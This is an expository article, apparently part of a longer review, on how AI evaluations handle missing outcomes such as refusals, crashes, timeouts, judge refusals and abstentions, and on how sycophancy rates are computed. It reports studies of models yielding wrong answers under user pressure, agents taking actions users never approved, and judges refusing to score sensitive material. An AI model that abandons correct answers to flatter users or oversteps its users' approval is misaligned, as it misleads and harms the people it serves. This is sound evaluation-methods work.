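Searching for stock phrases catches only some refusals. In *MANAGERBENCH*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two options in 2,440 business scenarios. One version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, limited to 128 tokens of hidden reasoning, failed to choose in 44.5% of them. A search of its replies for phrases such as "cannot choose" found no matches. Its replies were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so it may often have run out of space while discussing the dilemma, before giving an answer. Simhi and colleagues attribute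 the failures to the restricted reasoning, which is compatible with this explanation.

A safer method is to classify every reply before scoring any. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five prompt formats. Hung labelled each reply as valid, a deflection, a hedge, a refusal, malformed or an error. A separate column recorded whether the reply was cut off at the length limit, because a truncated reply can still contain a readable answer.

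### Losses differ between models and tasks

In ManagerBench, the seven other model configurations failed to choose in 0.2% to 4.7% of scenarios. One of them, the same Gemini model without the limit on reasoning, failed in only 0.2%. Changing a single setting can therefore raise the share of lost items from almost none to nearly half.

The LALA losses were just as concentrated. Of 860 failed replies in the second run, 757 came from one model, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, which failed on 35.5% of its prompts. Its failed records held token identifiers but no readable text. It had returned no blanks in the first run, when Foster and colleagues used a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and the original wording of the questions. Twelve of the 17 models had no blanks or failures in either run.

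Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured unreadable answers for 36 models on 15 tasks. They told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" and the answer, and used a text-matching rule to extract it. These are some of their failure rates:

| Model | ARC-Challenge (school science) | GPQA (graduate science) | GSM8K (word problems) | MATH (competition problems) | AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) |
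|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.1% | 25.2% | 1.2% | 18.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0% | 7.4% | 25.4% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 50.0% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.3% | 51.1% | 1.3% | 15.8% | 80.0% |

Unreadable answers were generally more common on harder tasks, so dropping them would make the test easier. Model size doesn't reliably predict how many answers will be unreadable. Larger models usually made fewer formatting errors, but on MATH the rule could extract answers from most of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's replies and hardly any of the 70-billion-parameter one's. A pilot on school science questions would not have revealed a problem with either model.

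A refusal rate can also depend on how a particular model reacts to a particular prompt. In Hung's study, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of scorable prompts, while no other model refused more than 1.3%. The models together refused 8.6% of prompts in the format that asks how much of one outcome is worth how much of another. These totals imply that Claude refused at least about 58% of the prompts in that format and at most about 8% of the rest. The figures support Hung's conclusion that a model's refusal rate on one instrument is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

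Missing scores also led to further losses during the analysis. Only 158 of the study's 3,000 combinations of model, instrument, outcome and repetition (5.3%) had no score, but the main statistical method needed a score for every combination. Hung therefore had to drop three of the eight models, including Claude, which left 62.5% of the combinations. All eight had passed a 50-prompt refusal screen beforehand.

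### Agent runs that crash or time out

An agent's score depends on its model, the *harness* (the software that connects the model to its tools) and the computer where it works. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer. For their analysis of failures, they kept only runs that passed, finished with a wrong result or timed out. They filtered out about 27% of the original runs as infrastructure failures, such as interrupted connections, login errors and crashed test environments.

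If the lost runs would have passed 10 percentage points less often than the kept ones, the pass rate among kept runs is 2.7 points too high. Failures labelled "infrastructure" may not be random. An earlier audit by the AI company Z.ai found that a missing software package crashed Anthropic's Claude Code harness on this benchmark. Fixing this and other problems in the test environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

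Timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed runs that Buchanan and colleagues kept. The share varied by harness, from 18% for Google's Gemini CLI to 68% for Claude Code. But the benchmark's tests still check the work an agent has done when it times out, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs they graded passed. If 30% of all runs timed out, marking every one as a failure without checking would lower the pass rate by about 3.5 points.

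A second agent benchmark shows how much the treatment of unfinished runs can affect a ranking. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 146 problems in analysing data on gene activity in tissues, with three runs per problem. The two Grok models averaged more than six formatting errors per run, against at most 0.06 for the others. All 119 runs that hit the 100-step limit were also from the Grok models, and all of them failed. The researchers checked the formatting errors by hand and attributed them to the models rather than the harness.

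They also broke down pass rates by the number of steps taken. This breakdown includes every successful run but omits some failed ones, probably those that ended without a gradable answer. Combining the groups gives the pass rate each model would have had without the omitted runs.

| Model | Pass rate over all 438 runs | Runs in the breakdown | Pass rate over those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% | 426 | 39.4% |
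| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 431 | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3% | 421 | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% | 425 | 28.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 24.7% | 336 | 32.1% |
| Grok-4 | 22.8% | 343 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.1% | 311 | 28.3% |

The published accuracies use all 438 runs and so count the omitted ones as failures, which is reasonable if the question is whether an agent completes the task. Without the omitted runs, Grok-4.1 moves from fifth place to third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro draws level with GPT-5.1, which had been 7 points ahead.

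In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced most such runs instead. They tested 18 pairings of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without written guides to the kind of work involved. Each combination needed three runs. They reran any run that had no score or had hit a provider's rate limit, and used a timed-out run only if no properly scored one was available. The 78 of 9,396 runs (0.8%) that still had no score, nearly all of them timeouts, counted as failures.

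The remaining failures can hardly have affected the main result. They made up 1.0% of runs with the guides and 0.6% without, while the guides raised the pass rate by 16.6 percentage points. But the 0.8% counts only failures left after replacement, so it doesn't measure how many runs Li and colleagues replaced.

### Four ways to treat a missing outcome

Researchers can exclude an unscored item, count it as a failure, run it again, or *impute* it, which means estimating its score from similar items. Counting it as a failure is ambiguous for a behaviour such as sycophancy, because a refusal may count as yielding or as not yielding.

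Suppose a sycophancy test has 1,000 items. After the user objects, the model refuses to continue on 100 of them and yields on 90 of the other 900. Excluding the refusals gives a rate of 90 out of 900, or 10%. Counting them as "did not yield" gives 90 out of 1,000, or 9%, and counting them as "yielded" gives 190 out of 1,000, or 19%.

Rerunning refused conversations means collecting new data. If the researcher repeats the 100 refused conversations once, and the model answers 60 of them and yields in 18 of those, the rate becomes 108 out of 960, or 11.3%, and 40 refusals remain.

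The researcher might impute the missing outcomes from the topic of each question. Suppose the model answered 200 medical items and yielded on 48 (24%), and answered 700 others and yielded on 42 (6%). If 80 of the 100 refusals were on medical items, the expected number of extra yields is 80 × 0.24 + 20 × 0.06 = 20.4, and the estimated rate is 110.4 out of 1,000, or 11.0%.

| Treatment of the 100 refusals | Calculation | Rate |
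|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 90 / 900 | 10.0% |
| Count as not yielding | 90 / 1,000 | 9.0% |
| Count as yielding | 190 / 1,000 | 19.0% |
| Rerun once, exclude the rest | 108 / 960 | 11.3% |
| Impute by topic | 110.4 / 1,000 | 11.0% |

Each of these methods relies on an assumption about the refused items. Excluding them assumes that the model would have yielded as often on them as on the items it answered. Imputing by topic assumes this only within each topic, which is better but still untested. Imputing also hides how many items are missing, since the result looks like a rate over 1,000 observed items.

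The choice can also change which of two models looks more sycophantic. If a second model never refuses and yields on 120 items, its rate is 12% under every policy. It looks more sycophantic than the first model if the researcher excludes the first model's refusals or codes them as "did not yield", but less sycophantic if the researcher codes them as yielding.

The point at which a model refuses also matters, and putting all refusals in one category would hide it. A model that declines the original question has given no answer to abandon, so the item doesn't test whether it yields to an objection, whereas a model that answers and then refuses to continue after an objection has at least been tested.

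Researchers comparing several models can drop an item only for the model that failed to answer it, which leaves each model with a different test, or drop it for every model. Foster and colleagues dropped items for every model in LALA's first run, keeping the 187 questions for which all 17 models had returned text. No score moved by more than 1.3 points. Claude Fable 5 rose from 72.3% to 73.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64.4% to 63.4%. They point out that a model can lose credit for a good answer because another model left the question blank.

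Some exclusions don't depend on the models' replies. *JMed48k* leaves out the same 93 exam questions for every model, because the Japanese health ministry had withdrawn them or had published no usable answer to them.

### Whether counting non-answers as wrong is conservative

Researchers sometimes defend scoring non-answers as wrong by calling it conservative, meaning that it can only understate the result. This is true for a single model's accuracy, because the missing answers might have been right, and counting them all as wrong gives the lowest accuracy the model could have had.

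Scoring unreadable replies as wrong understates accuracy much more for some models than for others. In BERT-as-a-Judge, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large model label every reply as right or wrong regardless of format, and its labels agreed with human ones 97.5% of the time. On the five mathematics tasks, unreadable replies lowered Llama-3 70B's measured accuracy by 29 points. About 65% of its replies were unreadable, so some 45% of those must have been correct. Llama-3 8B had about 27% unreadable replies but lost only 0.8 points to them, so nearly all of them were wrong.

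Counting failed replies as zero gives a conservative score for a single model, but it can distort comparisons between models that fail at different rates. In LALA's second run, which counted failed replies as zero, Ministral Reasoning scored 19.3% and Ministral Instruct 27.9%. On the 199 questions for which the Reasoning model produced at least one usable reply, it scored 29.8% and Instruct 28.3%. Instruct's 8.6-point lead therefore reflects how often the Reasoning model returned nothing readable, which is a drawback for users but not evidence of weaker literary analysis.

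ManagerBench has 1,428 scenarios that offer a choice between meeting a business goal by harming people and missing the goal safely. Another 1,012 scenarios are controls, where meeting the goal harms only cheap objects and is the right choice. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets, which is pulled towards the lower rate. Simhi and colleagues count a non-answer as wrong in both sets because a safe option was always available.

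Under this rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4 with unrestricted reasoning and 40.2 with restricted reasoning. Simhi and colleagues advise caution about the lower score, but still cite the difference as a sign that more reasoning can help. The restricted version gave 490 right answers in each set and answered 1,354 scenarios in all. Its score on the scenarios it answered is 2 × 490 / 1,354, or 72.4, which is higher than the unrestricted version's score. Non-answers alone could therefore account for the whole 27-point gap. This doesn't prove that restricting the reasoning was harmless, because the answered scenarios may have been easier.

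The coding of non-answers can determine whether a behaviour rate is too high or too low. The restricted model chose the safe option in 34.3% of the 1,428 scenarios involving people and the harmful option in at most 26%. Counting every response that wasn't safe as harmful would raise the harm rate to 65.7%. The model gave 1,086 non-answers in total, and at most 522 of them were on controls, because it got the other 490 controls right. At least 564 were therefore in the scenarios involving people, which leaves at most 374 harmful choices.

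The cautious choice also depends on the claim. A developer who wants to show that a model rarely yields to users should, to be cautious, code refusals as yielding, which gives 19% in the example above. A critic who wants to show that it often yields should code them as not yielding, which gives 9%.

### When a rerun selects for success

Rerunning is harmless when the failure had nothing to do with what the agent was doing. If a server goes down for ten minutes and cuts off every run in progress, new runs of the same tasks are a fair replacement if the model and settings haven't changed. Excluding the interrupted runs would be riskier, because long runs are more likely to be in progress when the server goes down, so the hardest tasks could end up with the fewest results.

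Crashes can bias a measured pass rate when some attempts at a task are more likely to crash than others. Suppose an agent takes a short route through a task on half its attempts and passes 80% of those. On the other half it takes a long route, on which it would pass 30% of the time, but half of these long attempts crash. Without crashes, its overall pass rate would be 55%.

Out of 100 attempts, 50 short ones finish and 40 of them pass, while 25 long ones finish and 7.5 of them pass on average. The pass rate among finished attempts is 47.5 out of 75, or 63%. Rerunning each crashed attempt until it finishes gives the same 63%, because each rerun can take the short route instead. The final data set has no missing runs, but its pass rate is still 8 points too high.

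Now suppose the route depends on the task, and half of the tasks always need the long one. Excluding crashed runs again gives 63%, because half of the results on the long tasks are missing. This time, rerunning until every task has a result brings the rate back to 55%. Reruns can therefore correct the bias when runs crash more often on some tasks than on others, but not when the worse attempts at a given task crash more often. Real crashes probably involve both.

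Replacing timeouts is riskier still, because the test partly measures speed. An agent that passes on 40% of its attempts, gives a wrong result on 20% and times out on 40% has a pass rate of 40% if timeouts count as failures. If researchers replace each timeout with an attempt that finishes, the rate rises to 40 out of 60, or 67%. Li and colleagues choose finished runs over timed-out ones, which could raise pass rates in the same way on tasks where timeouts are common.

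Giving the agent more time avoids this selection but changes what the test measures, from what the agent can finish within the standard time limits to something closer to what it can do at all. Buchanan and colleagues extended the limits to as much as 32 times the original. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. Most of that gap disappeared under the longer limits.

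Rerunning refusals raises a similar problem. A model that refuses a question on one attempt may answer it on the next, so a researcher who repeats the question until the model answers will eventually have a label for nearly every item. The resulting flip rate describes only conversations in which the model answered, and excludes those in which a user asks once and gets a refusal.

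## Judge models that refuse or fail to give a label

An evaluation can also lose an item after the model has replied, because the judge gives no usable label. The saved transcript still shows whether the model yielded to the user, so a person or a second judge can label it without running the model again. This makes a missing label easier to fix than a missing reply, but also easier to overlook, because the log contains a complete reply for every item.

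Labels are most likely to be missing for sensitive material, because the judge has to read what it labels, and a conversation about poisons or self-harm can trigger its safety training or its provider's filter. A safety evaluation can therefore lose the cases it was designed to measure, while an arithmetic test loses few labels this way.

### Refusals and malformed verdicts

*JudgeSense* uses four tasks to test judges' sensitivity to wording. In one, the judge decides which of two passages better answers a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of these calls. On the same prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. None of the three models refused any calls in the other three tasks, which covered factual statements, summaries and chatbot replies.

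Sonnet judged each of the 250 medical items four times, with the passages in both orders and under two wordings. Those 1,000 calls had three kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Calls | How *JudgeSense* treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 583 | Compares it with the verdict under the other wording |
| Refusal, flagged by the provider | 249 | Removes the pair of calls |
| Malformed, a finished reply with no readable verdict | 168 | Keeps the pair and counts it as a disagreement |

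Software that checks only whether it can read a verdict would combine the last two rows and report a "format failure" rate of 417 out of 1,000, or 41.7%. But Sonnet attempted only 751 of the calls, and 168 of those replies, or 22.4%, were malformed. Clearer formatting instructions might fix the 168 malformed replies but would probably do little to reduce the 249 refusals.

Separating refusals from failures to give a label takes some care because providers flag refusals differently. Anthropic's software returns "refusal" as the reason for stopping, services compatible with OpenAI's return "content_filter", and Google's returns "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A program that recognises only one of these conventions would report a refusal rate of zero for models from providers that use the others.

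*JudgeSense* keeps malformed replies because the judge finished an answer, even if the software could not read it. It removes refusals because a judge that refuses has not given two conflicting verdicts. Treating "refused" as a third label would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would look perfectly consistent.

Removing refusals could still hide an effect of the wording if a judge answers under one wording and refuses under the other. *JudgeSense* also reports a *refusal discordance rate*, the share of pairs in which the judge refused exactly one of the two calls. Refusals left 130 of Sonnet's 500 pairs without a result. Those pairs contained 249 refusals, so Sonnet must have refused both wordings in 119 of them and only one in the other 11, a discordance rate of 2.2% (11 of 500). Its refusals evidently depended much more on the passages than on the wording. Even so, the 130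 pairs leave worst-case bounds on Sonnet's consistency 26 percentage points apart.

Removing refusals also leaves each judge with a different set of items. To check whether this affected the comparison, the developers recalculated the results on the *common support*, the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude judges had answered under both wordings. The estimated effects of rewording changed by only −0.8 percentage points for Haiku, −0.1 for Opus and +0.3 for Sonnet, so the different sets of items did not cause the differences between the judges.

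This check can't show how Sonnet would have judged the 63 excluded items, but Haiku refused none of them, so its results offer a hint. Dropping a quarter of the items shifted Haiku's measured effect of rewording by 0.8 points. By the identity K − P = (1 − c) × (K − D), the effect differed by only about 3 points between the dropped items and the rest. For Haiku, at least, the items Sonnet refused were not very unusual.

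Malformed replies distorted Sonnet's result more than refusals did. Rewording appeared to lower its agreement by 15.8 points, compared with 5.8 for Haiku and 3.6 for Opus. But 32.7% of its attempted replies were malformed under one wording in each pair and 12.2% under the other, and each unreadable reply counted as a disagreement. Two of the five wordings in rotation didn't restrict the judge to a one-letter answer, which may explain part of the gap. The developers therefore don't treat Sonnet's figure as evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

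### Prompts that a judge will not score

A judge can also refuse the same prompt every time. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) compared six small language models on a Portuguese version of the MT-Bench chatbot test, with Claude scoring each reply from 1 to 10. Claude refused to score any model's reply to two of the six safety prompts. The safety average therefore covered only four prompts, and the published results did not show this.

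Claude's provider returns such a refusal as a successful response, so the software raised no error. Menezes and colleagues searched their project's earlier reports on this test and found the same gap in all eight. They now print the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals for each model. They also recommend recording refusals item by item.

All six models lost the same two prompts, so they were compared on the same set, but that set contained only the four prompts that Claude did not refuse to judge. Manacá averaged 9.00 and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. That gap is a total of three points, which a single reply could account for. In a separate test with 218 harmful requests, Manacá declined 97.2% and Tucano2-qwen 70.6%. The two tests measure different things, reply quality and refusals, but the larger one is much better evidence of how often each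 model complies.

The larger test used a phrase-matching rule instead of a judge. Such a rule labels every reply, but the label can be wrong. It classified six of Manacá's replies as non-refusals. When the researchers read those six, they found that four were refusals in unexpected words and only one was a real safety failure.

Comparing a judge's refusals across models can help show what caused them. If the judge refuses an item for every model, the cause is probably the prompt, but if it refuses for only some models, the cause may be their replies, which distorts the measured rate more. Suppose model A gives harmful replies to 40 of 100 requests and model B to 10, and the judge declines to label half of the harmful replies but labels all the safe ones. A's measured rate is then 20 out of 80, or 25%, and B's is 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, so the refusals lower A's rate by 15 points and B's by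 less than 5.

### Labels lost in formatting

Many labels can go missing even when the material is not sensitive. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. About 18,000 of 193,000 judgements (9.7%) produced no label. Each judge had to repeat the feedback and its line number along with the verdict, and the software discarded a verdict if it could not match these to the original. Larger judges generally lost fewer labels than smaller ones.

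Jain and colleagues recovered many of the lost labels by accepting near matches in the text, matching ranges of line numbers by their first line, and treating words such as "incorrect" as "invalid". This reduced the share of missing labels to 3.5%. They also had human labels for six of the 14 models, so they could compare the estimated share of valid feedback with the true share. With a majority vote of the 14 judges, the largest error fell from 14.8 percentage points before the repair to 4.8 after it.

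The missing labels distorted the results so much because of the voting rule. Feedback counted as valid only if at least eight of the 14 judges labelled it valid, so a missing label had the same effect as a vote for "invalid". More than 90% of the feedback was in fact valid, so most of these extra "invalid" votes were wrong. Missing labels had little effect on a rule that counted feedback as invalid only if at least four judges labelled it invalid. That rule's largest error after the repair was 2.8 points.

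The missing votes probably also clustered on the same pieces of feedback. If each judge recognised valid feedback 96% of the time and lost 9.7% of its labels independently of the other judges, only about one valid item in a thousand would end up with fewer than eight "valid" votes, which is too few to have moved the estimate by 10 points.

When a judge labels many items in one request, a label missing from the middle of the list can shift every later label onto the wrong item. In a side experiment for *JudgeSense*, a judge labelled items in batches of 50, and one batch came back eight labels short. For this reason, the developers discarded that batch and ran it again.

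### Judges that may answer "N/A"

Sometimes a judge is right not to give a label. Five judges in *JudgeSense* answered "UNCLEAR" for some of the summaries they were supposed to rate from 1 to 5, and the software counted this as malformed output. Other evaluations let the judge abstain, but researchers then have to decide how to score an abstention.

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested judges that score replies to questions about images. They removed or altered part of the material, for example by replacing the image with a black square, and checked whether the judge lowered its score as it should. They then repeated the test on three judges, allowing them to answer "N/A", and excluded the items on which a judge did so.

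The overall reliability score, on which 1 is best, changed only modestly. It fell from 0.612 to 0.595 for GPT-5 mini, which abstained on 17.2% of the items, from 0.660 to 0.607 for Qwen3-VL, which abstained on 26.1%, and from 0.647 to 0.605 for LLaVA-Critic, which abstained on 6.5%. Lee and colleagues take this as support for their original test, but the score is an average, and some of the changes within it were much larger. When they removed both the question and the image, leaving only the reply, two of the judges abstained almost every time.

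The table shows the results for those items. A score of 0 means the judge never lowered its rating, and 1 means it always lowered the rating to the minimum. The last column shows the scores recalculated with full credit for each abstention.

| Judge | Score without "N/A" | Abstained | Score on the remaining items | Score if abstaining is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.337 | 87.3% | 0.148 | 0.89 |
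| Qwen3-VL | 0.410 | 95.6% | 0.117 | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 0.420 | 20.1% | 0.238 | 0.39 |

LLaVA-Critic looks like the best of the three judges if abstentions are excluded, mostly because it abstained least. "N/A" is surely the right response when a judge is given a reply without the question or the image, so excluding it removes the cases that a judge handled well and leaves the ones it handled badly. If judges get credit for abstaining, LLaVA-Critic comes last by a wide margin.

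### Judges that never abstain

A judge that labels every item may be labelling some that it should abstain on. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models marked short answers to 3,800 medical exam questions. Raters could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of those to the hardest.

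Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models that agreed most closely with the physicians, didn't abstain on any of the 19,000 answers. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. Some of the definite labels on hard questions may therefore be guesses, and a user of the data can't tell which ones.

The comparison is limited because physicians, unlike models, specialise. A neurologist may have good reason to skip a question about children's medicine. The measured agreement also excludes abstentions, so the physicians were tested only on answers they felt able to judge, and the two models on nearly everything. This makes it more impressive that Gemini 3 Flash came close to a typical physician's agreement with the others (0.694 against 0.709, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

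The two models that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B (6.4%) and Qwen3-4B (4.2%), agreed least with the physicians, so abstaining more often is not a sign of a better judge either. Qwen3-4B even abstained slightly more on the easiest questions than on the hardest. Philipp and colleagues recommend assessing agreement and coverage together, and checking whether a judge abstains on the items it would have got wrong.

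In a sycophancy test, forced guesses can move the rate in either direction. Suppose a judge can't decide on 100 of 1,000 replies, and the model yielded in 90 of the other 900. If the judge has to answer and splits its guesses evenly, the measured rate is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. If it abstains, the rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%, with 90% coverage. The 10% figure is right if the model yielded in 10 of the unclear replies, but 14% is closer if it yielded in 40. Abstention's main advantage is that it identifies the 100 replies a person should read.

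### Runs that two graders leave unsettled

An item can also end up without a label when two judges disagree. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants take actions that their users never approved, such as emailing a stranger. The researchers work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, one of the assistants tested. They used automatic checks of mailboxes and orders where possible, and graders from two model families judged the remaining cases. They left a run unmeasured if the graders could not settle it, presumably because the graders disagreed.

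Olieslagers and colleagues reran a task when the simulated world around the assistant had failed, but not when the graders could not settle the result. This distinction is sensible because rerunning unsettled tasks until the graders agreed would replace borderline behaviour with clear-cut behaviour.

Leaving out inconclusive runs drops borderline cases, just as a unanimity rule for human annotators does. The study's rule that an inconclusive run never counts as a pass is less strict than it sounds, because such a run doesn't count as a failure either.

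Few results were missing in this study. Each of the six systems had 180 planned runs that tempted it to overstep, and 169 to 175 of those runs had a result. Some results were missing for other reasons, such as mistakes by the simulated user. The missing results were not spread evenly, since GPT-5.6 Sol had no measured run on two of the 60 tasks. Even so, they can't explain Fo's lead over the three models that ran with only basic instructions. Fo had violations in 10 of 172 runs, compared with 43 of 174 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of those three models. If all eight of Fo's missing runs were violations and none of Opus's six were, the rates would still be 10% and 24%.

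## Measuring sycophancy only on questions the model first answers correctly

Many sycophancy tests remove items deliberately, whereas refusals, crashes and missing labels are mostly accidents. The researcher asks a question and keeps it only if the model's first answer is right. The user then objects, and the researcher counts how often the model switches to a wrong answer. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and then switches to a wrong answer on 140 of them, its sycophancy rate is 140/700, or 20%, and the other 300 questions have no effect on it.

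The argument for this filter is that a model can't abandon knowledge it never had. Suppose one model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly and abandons all 300 answers, while another answers 900 correctly and abandons 300 of them. Both abandon a correct answer on 30% of the full set. Among questions first answered correctly, the rates are 100% and 33%, which seem to describe much better how easily each model gives in.

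### Changes in both directions

An objection can also change a model's answer from wrong to right. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) called this progressive sycophancy, and a change from right to wrong regressive sycophancy. They put 500 algebra questions and 500 medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The user argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. The objections had four strengths, from plain disagreement to an invented citation. Each came either after the model's answer or in a fresh conversation, before the model had answered.

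Fanous and colleagues found that models changed their answers when challenged in 58.2% of cases, with 43.5% progressive changes (from wrong to right) and 14.7% regressive ones (from right to wrong). Gemini had the highest overall rate (62.5%) but the lowest regressive rate (9.3%, against 18.3% for Claude Sonnet). Judged by the overall rate alone, Gemini would seem the worst of the three, although most of its changes were corrections. The study dropped cases in which a model abstained or went off topic, which left about 41% of Gemini's planned replies, the lowest share of the three, and 84% of GPT-4o's.

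Fanous and colleagues got the 14.7% by dividing the 2,250 regressive changes by all 15,345 scored replies, including those that followed a wrong first answer. It is therefore not the share of right answers that the models abandoned. In 6,679 replies the model moved from wrong to right, so at most 8,666 replies followed a right answer. The regressive changes make up at least 26% of those.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reused the *SycEval* design on three families of open models, but calculated the regressive rate as a share of the replies that followed a right answer. Their rates for the finished models were 43% to 68%. They attribute this definition to Fanous and colleagues, but the 14.7% published in *SycEval* was not calculated this way, so the two papers' regressive rates are not comparable.

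Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, define the two directions formally and use different feedback for each. They split the questions by whether the first answer was right and calculate two rates:

Yielding rate = right answers that become wrong after an objection / all first answers that were right

Updating rate = wrong answers that become right after evidence / all first answers that were wrong

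A good model should have a low yielding rate, because the objection contains no new evidence, and a high updating rate, because the evidence is a reference note supporting the right answer.

When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, its yielding rate fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its updating rate fell by 53.7 points. The model had become more stubborn in general. A researcher who kept only the questions it first answered correctly would have seen only the fall in yielding and recorded the training as a clear success.

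### Each model is scored on its own questions

Filtering by correctness means that each model is tested on a different set of questions. A stronger model answers more of the hard questions correctly, so its sycophancy test includes more of them.

Suppose a test has 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones, and under pressure two models each abandon 5% of their right answers to easy questions and 30% of those to hard ones. The weaker model gets 500 easy and 100 hard questions right, so it abandons 25 + 30 = 55 of 600 answers, or 9.2%. The stronger one gets 600 easy and 300 hard questions right, so it abandons 30 + 90 = 120 of 900, or 13.3%. The stronger model looks more sycophantic only because it gets more hard questions right, so they make up a third of its right answers, compared with a sixth of the weaker model's.

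A real case appears in the results of Yang and colleagues, who tested Tülu 3 8B before and after instruction training, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows the share of maths questions in the pool.

| Tülu 3 8B | Regressive rate, maths | Regressive rate, medicine | Pooled rate | Maths share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
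| Before instruction training | 54.6% | 61.2% | 59.0% | 33% |
| After instruction training | 27.6% | 79.6% | 50.9% | 55% |

The pooled rate fell by 8 points, but the mix of questions also changed, probably because the trained model solved many more maths problems. If maths had still made up a third of the pool, the rate after training would have been about 62%, slightly higher than before. So whether training made the model more or less sycophantic overall depends on how the two subjects are weighted.

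Accuracy figures can sometimes show whether a gap between models could arise because they were scored on different questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, Ma and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was right on 35.1% of questions and yielded on 60.1% of those. The corresponding figures were 21.8% and 47.2% for Gemma 3 4B, and 24.7% and 6.1% for Qwen3 8B.

Suppose Llama also correctly answered every question that Gemma or Qwen3 did. Its yielding rate on Gemma's questions could then be as low as 36%, so Gemma might yield more often than Llama on the questions they share. On Qwen3's questions, Llama's rate would be at least 43%. Under this assumption, the difference in questions could explain the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between Llama and Qwen3.

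A more direct solution is to compare models only on the questions that both first answered correctly. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* when they moved an instruction about answer format out of the user's objection and into the original question. On the 42 questions that Qwen2.5-3B first answered correctly, the move raised its yielding rate by 14.3 percentage points. On the 36 of these that Qwen3-4B also answered correctly, the rise was 19.0 points.

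On the other six questions, the average fall must therefore have been about 14 points. Leaving them out also lowered the p-value from 0.085 to 0.046, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Gupta and colleagues sensibly don't rely on either figure alone. Their main claim is that the two models reacted differently on the shared questions, where Qwen3-4B's yielding rate fell by 7.8 points. Using shared questions also has a drawback, since they tend to be the easier ones that the weaker model could also answer.

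Studies can also leave the questions unfiltered. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models all 14,042 questions of the MMLU knowledge test, with and without a student's suggestion. When the student mentioned a wrong answer, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell by as much as 15 points. Every model has the same denominator, but one that starts at 68% accuracy, as GPT-4.1-nano did, has fewer right answers to lose than one that starts at 84%, which is the problem the correctness filter was meant to solve.

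### Right answers reached by luck

A question can also pass the filter because the model guessed correctly. Suppose a model reliably answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 400. About 100 of those guesses will be right, so the researcher will keep about 700 questions, including about 100 that the model only guessed.

Now the researcher asks the 700 questions again, with no objection. If the model draws each guess afresh, three quarters of the lucky answers will change to wrong ones. That is 75 of 700, or 10.7%, with no pressure at all. The figure depends heavily on how much the model knows:

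| Questions the model knows | Questions kept | Kept by luck | Change to wrong with no pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 925 | 25 | 2.0% |
| 600 | 700 | 100 | 10.7% |
| 200 | 400 | 200 | 37.5% |

A weak model can look more sycophantic because the questions it first answers correctly include lucky guesses, and a strong model can look more sycophantic because its set includes hard questions. These two errors usually won't cancel out.

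Accuracy over the full set doesn't have this problem. In the first example, the model also redraws its 300 wrong guesses, and 75 of them become right. These offset the 75 right answers that become wrong, so the total stays at 700. The correctness filter misses the gains because it drops every question the model first got wrong.

The 10.7% is probably too high for most real tests, because the first answer is usually still in the conversation when the user objects, and models tend to stick to answers they have already given. Only a matched control without the objection can measure the true figure for a given model.

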